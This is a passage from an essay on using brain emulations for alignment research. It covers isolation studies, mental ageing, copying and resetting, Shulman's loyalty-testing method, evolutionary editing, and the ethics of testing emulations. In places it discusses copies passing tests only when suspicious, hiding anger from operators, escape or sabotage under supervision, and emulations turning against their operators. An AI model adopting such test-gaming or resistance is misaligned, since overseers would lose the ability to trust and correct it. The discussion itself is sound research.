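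The closest experiment with living people is Mars500, a simulated flight to Mars that ran in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) describes how six healthy men spent 520 days in a 550-cubic-metre chamber, wore wrist monitors that tracked their rest and activity, and took weekly psychological tests. All six completed the mission without major health problems, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, and an earlier 105-day trial had shown no change in stress or sleep.

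The six men reacted very differently to the longer mission. Basner and colleagues found no behavioural disturbance or distress in two of them. Another developed lasting insomnia and often did badly on tests of alertness. The two most stressed men accounted for 85 per cent of the conflicts the crew reported. These problems arose even though the organisers had chosen the crew partly for their psychological health, and the men had company and knew when the mission would end.

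The Mars500 crew also had to wait for replies from the outside world, as a fast emulation would. *During the Long Way to Mars* lists a communication lag among the mission's conditions. On a real trip to Mars, a signal can take up to about 45 minutes to reach Earth and return. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 45 minutes of its own time if its operators replied in just under three seconds. If they took an hour, it would wait about six weeks.

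A sample of six can show that problems occur, but not how often. The experiment was also short for an emulation. At 1,000 times human speed, 520 days pass in twelve and a half hours, so an emulation left running from six in the evening until seven the next morning would experience more time than the whole experiment covered. But an emulation's virtual home could be much larger and more pleasant than the experiment's sealed chamber in Moscow.

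### Losing flexibility with age

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that emulations would wear out mentally even though they have no bodies to age, because brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become inflexible as they gain experience. Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries, an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. Hanson has since called that figure a guess.

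The argument relies on a comparison with software, which often gets harder to change the more programmers adapt it. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offered the Linux operating system as a counterexample. Linux began as a tool for one type of personal computer, and decades of patches have made it far more flexible. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson replies that such systems last because their core design still suits the problem. People can keep adding to them, but they usually have to start again if a new problem needs a different core design. An emulation might likewise keep learning new facts for centuries while becoming unable to rethink its basic approach. That would be a serious handicap in alignment research, where nobody knows which approach is right.

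A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that living people decline mentally because their cells age. Muscles and livers deteriorate too, and people don't attribute that to too much experience. If cell ageing is the only cause, an emulation that didn't copy it might stay sharp indefinitely. Another commenter objected that old scientists tend to cling to outdated theories, which is hard to explain by cell ageing alone. But old scientists have also built their careers on those theories, which could explain their reluctance to abandon them. In living people, experience and biological age increase together, so ordinary studies of ageing can't easily show how a mind with 300 years of experience and a 40-year-old brain would fare.

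Age might make an emulation more trustworthy in other ways. Hanson expects older emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more agreeable and conscientious. The panels that Wright and colleagues combined support the last two predictions, at least up to age 90. Hanson also expects older emulations to be more open to new ideas and experiences, but Wright and colleagues found that openness falls by about half a standard deviation. An elderly emulation might therefore be honest and hard-working but reluctant to consider that its research programme had failed.

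### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to give a fast emulation ordinary human contact is to slow it down for conversations, or to pause it while it waits for a reply. The cost is larger than it looks. Suppose an emulation that normally runs at 1,000 times human speed spends one hour of each subjective week (168 hours) talking to people at their speed. That hour takes one calendar hour, and the other 167 take 0.167 calendar hours between them. Its average speedup is then

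168 ÷ (1 + 0.167) ≈ 144

So one hour of conversation a week removes about 86 per cent of the speedup. An hour a day would reduce the speedup to about 23 times, and even an hour a month would reduce it to about 420 times. Gwern makes the same point using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that when one part of a job becomes very fast, the slow parts determine how long the whole job takes. Over a four-year lead, weekly conversations would leave the emulation with about 576 subjective years instead of 4,000. That is still a lot of research time, so giving up most of the speedup for regular contact might be worthwhile.

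Operators could give a fast emulation company without buying more hardware if they ran the whole group at a lower speed. Hanson estimates that the hardware cost of an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so the hardware for one emulation at 1,000 times human speed could run ten at 100 times. In four years, each of the ten would live through 400 subjective years, and together they would still do 4,000 years of work. The operators would lose the chance to have one mind pursue a single line of thought for longer than 400 years, which may be no loss if Hanson is right about mental ageing. The slower speed would also cut the subjective wait for an outside answer to a tenth. Outsiders would have just as much work to check, though, because the group would produce 1,000 researcher-years of work every calendar year, the same as the lone emulation. If human reviewers couldn't keep up, the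 ten might still go wrong together.

Neither pauses nor company would stop an emulation from growing old, so operators would need to limit its subjective age or length of service. A 20-year term would keep an emulation of a 45-year-old within an age range for which there is plenty of evidence from living people. At 1,000 times human speed, the term would end after about a week. If each replacement needed five years to learn what its predecessor knew, training would take up a quarter of each term. Operators wouldn't have to delete the retired emulation, since running it at human speed would cost about a thousandth as much as before.

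Term limits work better against mental decline than against drift. New researchers would learn the group's assumptions along with its technical results from their predecessors, so the culture could keep drifting even though nobody stayed for more than 20 years. To catch this, operators would need some newcomers to assess the work before they met the people who had done it.

Most of these difficulties would be mild for the first emulations if they ran at only five times human speed. A four-year lead would then fit within a single 20-year term. A one-hour meeting would take five hours of an emulation's time, which is tiresome but not isolating. An emulation of a 45-year-old would finish the project at a subjective age of 65, after a career of ordinary length.

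## Copying, resetting and editing an emulation

Operators can limit an emulation's term of service and, when each term ends, restart the same person from a saved state, which is a stored copy of the emulation at one moment. They can also run several copies at once, test some before relying on the others, or alter the software between runs.

### What copies have in common

Copies of one saved state start with the same values, knowledge and blind spots. Suppose that operators ask three copies to check a safety proof, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of missing an error in it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them miss the error is

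3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3 per cent. But if the error lies in a branch of statistics that the original never understood, all three will probably miss it, and so would 3,000. A second opinion from a copy is therefore worth much less than one from a different person.

Copies become more independent as they have different experiences, but they may stop wanting the same things. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of how long institutions could keep their goals, points out that copies could also conflict because each might pursue its own happiness.

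Copying is most useful for testing. Someone who offers a living researcher the same bribe twice learns little from the second refusal, because the researcher remembers the first offer. Operators could instead offer the bribe to 1,000 copies of an emulated researcher, with different amounts and excuses, and no copy would remember the others' offers. Salamon suggested that operators could test and retest a person, restarting them from the beginning each time, and then give them a very carefully defined role. She added that moral objections might prevent this.

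### Shulman's method

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, turns this into a way to produce emulations "with trusted motivations". It has five steps:

1. Save a state of the emulation.
2. Start copies from it, give them exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly.
3. If the results are good, start new copies from the same state and run each one for a short time.
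4. Delete each copy before its experiences can change its values. The copies have consented to this.
5. Start a fresh copy for the next piece of work.

Shulman writes mainly about economics. People work much better when they are rested and interested, so a firm could save an emulation at its best moment and use a new copy for every short task. Shulman guesses that this might multiply output several times for tasks under an hour. Superorganisms, Shulman's term for groups of emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, could then outcompete emulations that want to stay alive.

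Some people might agree to such a life. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity matters, not personal identity as such. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone with a view like Parfit's might consider deletion followed by a restart no worse than forgetting a drunken night. Others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

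But the survey asked about a person with a single successor. A copy that faces deletion after a month's work won't have a successor that remembers the month, and it may feel differently about the plan than the original who agreed to it. Selecting people who are relaxed about deletion would also leave operators with fewer candidates, and being relaxed about deletion is no evidence of good judgement.

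If 3,000 copies face staged temptations and none gives in, operators can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would give in to temptations of that kind. But if Dai is right, this is weak evidence of how they would behave in very different situations. The copies would also remember agreeing to staged tests, so they would have reason to suspect one whenever an unusual opportunity came up. A copy that behaved well only when it was suspicious might pass every test. To detect this by observing the software directly, operators would need to know what disloyalty looks like in a brain.

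### Hanson's response

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objects that using brief copies of a single central emulation would greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Operators who keep only one version would have to choose the copy that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Dearnaley expects that merging would almost certainly work for copies that had been apart for a short time, perhaps even months, but gives no method. If merging worked, it might combine the copies' changes in values along with their skills.

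Hanson thinks that making human minds more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long favoured people who fit well into loyal teams. He also thinks that property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits Shulman expects from shared values, and do so more easily. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for them.

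Much of this response concerns whether superorganisms would take over an economy, but a small research project doesn't need to take over an economy. Contracts wouldn't help operators much, since operators can't use a contract to check whether a safety argument is sound. The objection about innovation is more serious for them, because an alignment project aims to find something new.

### What a reset throws away

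Suppose operators run a researcher for one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed and reset it after every subjective month. The year contains

1,000 subjective years × 12 months = 12,000 terms

of about 44 calendar minutes each. A fresh copy knows nothing that its predecessors discovered. If it spends seven of its 30 days reading their notes, then 7 ÷ 30, or about 23 per cent, of the working time is lost. That is roughly 230 of the 1,000 years.

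Seven days is probably too few. If every copy left one page of notes, the last one would have nearly 12,000 pages to read, or about 1,700 a day. Many of those pages would use ideas the original never learned. If a newcomer needed five years to master the project, as in the earlier example of 20-year terms, month-long terms would produce almost nothing after the early stages.

There would also be 12,000 chances a year for something to go wrong. If each term brought one serious temptation, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 12 betrayals a year. Even 3,000 successful tests can barely rule out a failure rate that high.

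Operators could avoid repeating the reading by saving a new state once a copy had learned the material. Shulman suggests this for jobs that take too long for a single run. But the new state would also contain any change in the copy's values. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and learning changes these too. Operators don't know how to save the knowledge without also saving the changes in values, so resetting limits value drift only to the extent that it limits learning.

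If operators saved a new state every subjective year for 1,000 years, the emulation would have as much opportunity to drift as one they never reset. If they compared each new state only with the previous one, they might miss a small change every time. Comparing each state with the first would make the total change easier to see.

Notes can pass on mistakes under resets, as they can under term limits, but a copy is less likely than a new person to catch them. If the 400th copy accepts a persuasive but wrong argument and writes it in the notes, the 401st will probably accept it too, because both copies started their terms with the same mind.

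Finnveden and colleagues write mainly about newly designed AI systems, but they propose a compromise that emulations could also use. Experienced systems would do the work, while less experienced versions, which have had less chance to drift, would supervise and test them. The supervisors might not understand every decision but might still be able to prevent a catastrophic one.

For important decisions, operators could start many copies of the original state and give them the same evidence in different orders. If copies that read the case for a safety method first all accept it, and those that read the criticisms first all reject it, the order is influencing them more than the evidence. If every copy accepts the method, operators have ruled out that problem, but the copies could still share a flaw.

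Deciding what to do is harder when a less experienced version rejects a more experienced one's conclusion. Finnveden and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of drift if the less experienced version has heard a faithful summary and is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken. But the more experienced version may simply know better. An institution that was worried enough about drift could forbid the troublesome line of thought, or even stop philosophical progress altogether. An alignment project could hardly do that, since it may depend on someone changing their mind about what a safe AI should do.

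### Loyalty to whom?

Shulman warns that the same method could serve a tyranny. A government could copy one saved state billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. It would replace the copies after a short period of work, so they would never drift from the official ideology. The copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Salamon made the same point when she joked that Big Brother could restart people from disk to keep their goals from changing.

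Resetting may suit police work better than research, because a guard reset to the same beliefs every month can still follow the same orders, while a scientist would have to catch up on the literature each time.

Hanson doubts that shared values would spread this far. Species and human organisations are often strongly loyal on small scales but much less so on large ones, and finding and removing differences in values might take a lot of resources. This is a good reason to doubt that competition would produce a world government of copies. It is less reassuring about a dictator already in power, who might gladly accept a less efficient police force if it would never disobey.

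The tests in Shulman's method measure loyalty to whatever the testers care about. Although they could help good operators find a trustworthy researcher, they would also help bad operators find an obedient one. Shulman hopes that people will shape the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, but this leaves open who would do the selecting.

### Editing for ability

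Operators might also want a more intelligent researcher. Someone on LessWrong proposed using evolutionary algorithms for this, which make many slightly different versions of something, keep those that do best on a test, and repeat with variations on the ones they kept. Operators could do this to an upload's brain without understanding how the brain works.

The proposer saw that this lack of understanding is also the danger. The process keeps any change that improves test scores, whatever else it does. Suppose one alteration makes an emulation better at mathematics by making it less distractible, partly because it notices other people's distress less. The process would keep that alteration because it raises mathematics scores. After many rounds, the emulation might be brilliant but no longer care about the people it was supposed to protect.

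Most of the altered copies would be worse off, because a random change to a working brain usually does harm. Shulman likewise expects that most such experiments would leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Hanson has argued that brains are too fragile for random changes to achieve much. The proposer replied that people can function after losing a whole brain hemisphere, and that electrical stimulation can improve performance on some narrow tasks. This evidence shows that brains can survive some kinds of damage and that small improvements are possible, but not that anyone could make large improvements without changing a person's values.

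People who ran an evolutionary algorithm on themselves might not be the most careful ones. Early scanning will probably destroy the brain and may often fail, so the first volunteers may be unusually willing to take risks. Anyone who then ran the algorithm would have to tolerate creating many psychologically broken copies. The proposer thought both effects would tend to exclude people who take caution and stable goals seriously. However, people keen on uploading are currently more likely than others to worry about AI safety, which might partly make up for this.

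One suggested remedy is to wait a long time between rounds, so that the improved emulations can work out how to reduce further drift. Another is to stop early, when the emulations are only somewhat more intelligent than humans, and have them design a safe AI. Stopping early seems better because it limits the number of changes. Waiting would mean relying on emulations whose values may already have shifted to decide which further shifts matter. It would also give their values more time to drift, even without further changes to the emulations.

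Testing would slow the process down if the only way to measure an emulation's ability was to let it attempt difficult problems. If each round took one subjective year, 100 rounds would take the emulations a century. Unaltered emulations running at the same speed would have plenty of time to watch for trouble, but if that speed were 1,000 times human speed, human supervisors would have only five weeks.

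Both remedies also require everyone who could edit emulations to show restraint. Shulman explains that in a fiercely competitive market, emulations would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, and a group with a modest advantage could outbid the rest. If an edit raised productivity but also raised the risk of insanity or changed values, groups that refused it might not survive. The LessWrong proposer therefore thought that heavy regulation or a monopoly would be safer than wide access. An alignment project in a race would face similar pressure, even if its staff fully understood the risks.

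### Editing for safety

The commenter under Dearnaley's post who wanted to edit and monitor an upload aimed instead to make it safer. The commenter was optimistic because neuroscientists already know a lot about brains and could experiment on an emulation with full power to read and change it. Dearnaley thinks that giving an upload the morals of an angel would be even harder than building an AI with them, and that persuading uploads to accept the procedure would be a political nightmare.

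Each edit to an emulation's motives makes people's knowledge of the original less relevant, and Salamon warned that edited brains can quickly become inhuman. If operators keep editing until the emulation passes their loyalty tests, they may only have made it better at passing those tests. To check whether it is loyal, they would need new tests that they hadn't used to choose the edits.

Faithful emulations may not be available at first. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), a conference talk, Shulman suggested that the first useful emulations might loosely resemble amnesiacs with brain damage, altered little by little to improve their performance. A company or state that waited for more trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous competitive advantage. Shulman proposed using the untrustworthy emulations to help make trustworthy ones sooner,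 with humans supervising their work to prevent escape or sabotage.

Supervision would reduce the speedup, but Shulman argued that research could still go much faster. Suppose a job takes a human team 100 days, emulations can do it in one, and humans need five days to check the result. The job would take six days, which is about 17 times faster. If checking took 50 days, the job would go only about twice as fast. The plan therefore works best on tasks where checking is easy. Making a brain model match recordings of a real brain might be one such task, though a model can match short recordings and still learn in the wrong way.

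### The emulation's side

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, ask what people might do to an emulation while finding out whether they can trust it. In their thought experiment, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company repeatedly deceives Emma into thinking she has escaped, and offers her false opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether her goals change, and resets her to earlier states when her work gets worse.

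Bradley and Saad argue that this could wrong Emma in ten ways, including by destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her and confining her, though they don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten. They consider it reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and they think even a 1 per cent chance of interests like a human's would be enough to require a justification for the treatment. In the example of monthly resets, if deleting a conscious copy amounts to killing a person, a 1 per cent chance that the copies are conscious would mean an expected 120 deaths a year.

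Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give the consent that might answer this objection. The company would have to shape her mind before she could agree to it, and she couldn't give informed consent while the company was deceiving her. An emulation of a trusted colleague would be in a better position, because the colleague could learn about the whole plan, including the deception, and agree to it before the scan. It is much less clear whether that agreement should bind a copy that later changes its mind.

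The old copies could be kept instead of deleted, but running them all would be expensive. Even at human speed, 12,000 retired copies would need about twelve times as much hardware as the original project. Storing them without running them would be far cheaper, but Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys such backups.

Mistreatment could also make an emulation dangerous. When Emma starts to believe it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief so she won't fight back. Dearnaley expects uploads to resent being treated as slaves, as any human would, and argues that a high-technology society isn't safe with even a few deeply disaffected people who have the skill to do great damage. A commenter replied that operators could switch off the troublemakers or copy them less often. That might work if the operators noticed in time,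 but it would also give every other copy a reason to hide its anger.

A reset would erase a copy's memory of being mistreated, but its successors could work out from the date and the notes how many copies had come before them. An emulation might then turn against its operators without any drift, corruption or loss of sanity. If the original person would risk their career to stop colleagues from abusing prisoners, a faithful copy might try to stop the project for the same reason. The original might take the copy's side if shown what had happened.

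Operators could reduce this risk by being honest about the tests, storing copies instead of deleting them, and letting any copy refuse to continue. These measures would make some tests less informative, since a copy that knows what the operators are looking for can more easily produce it.
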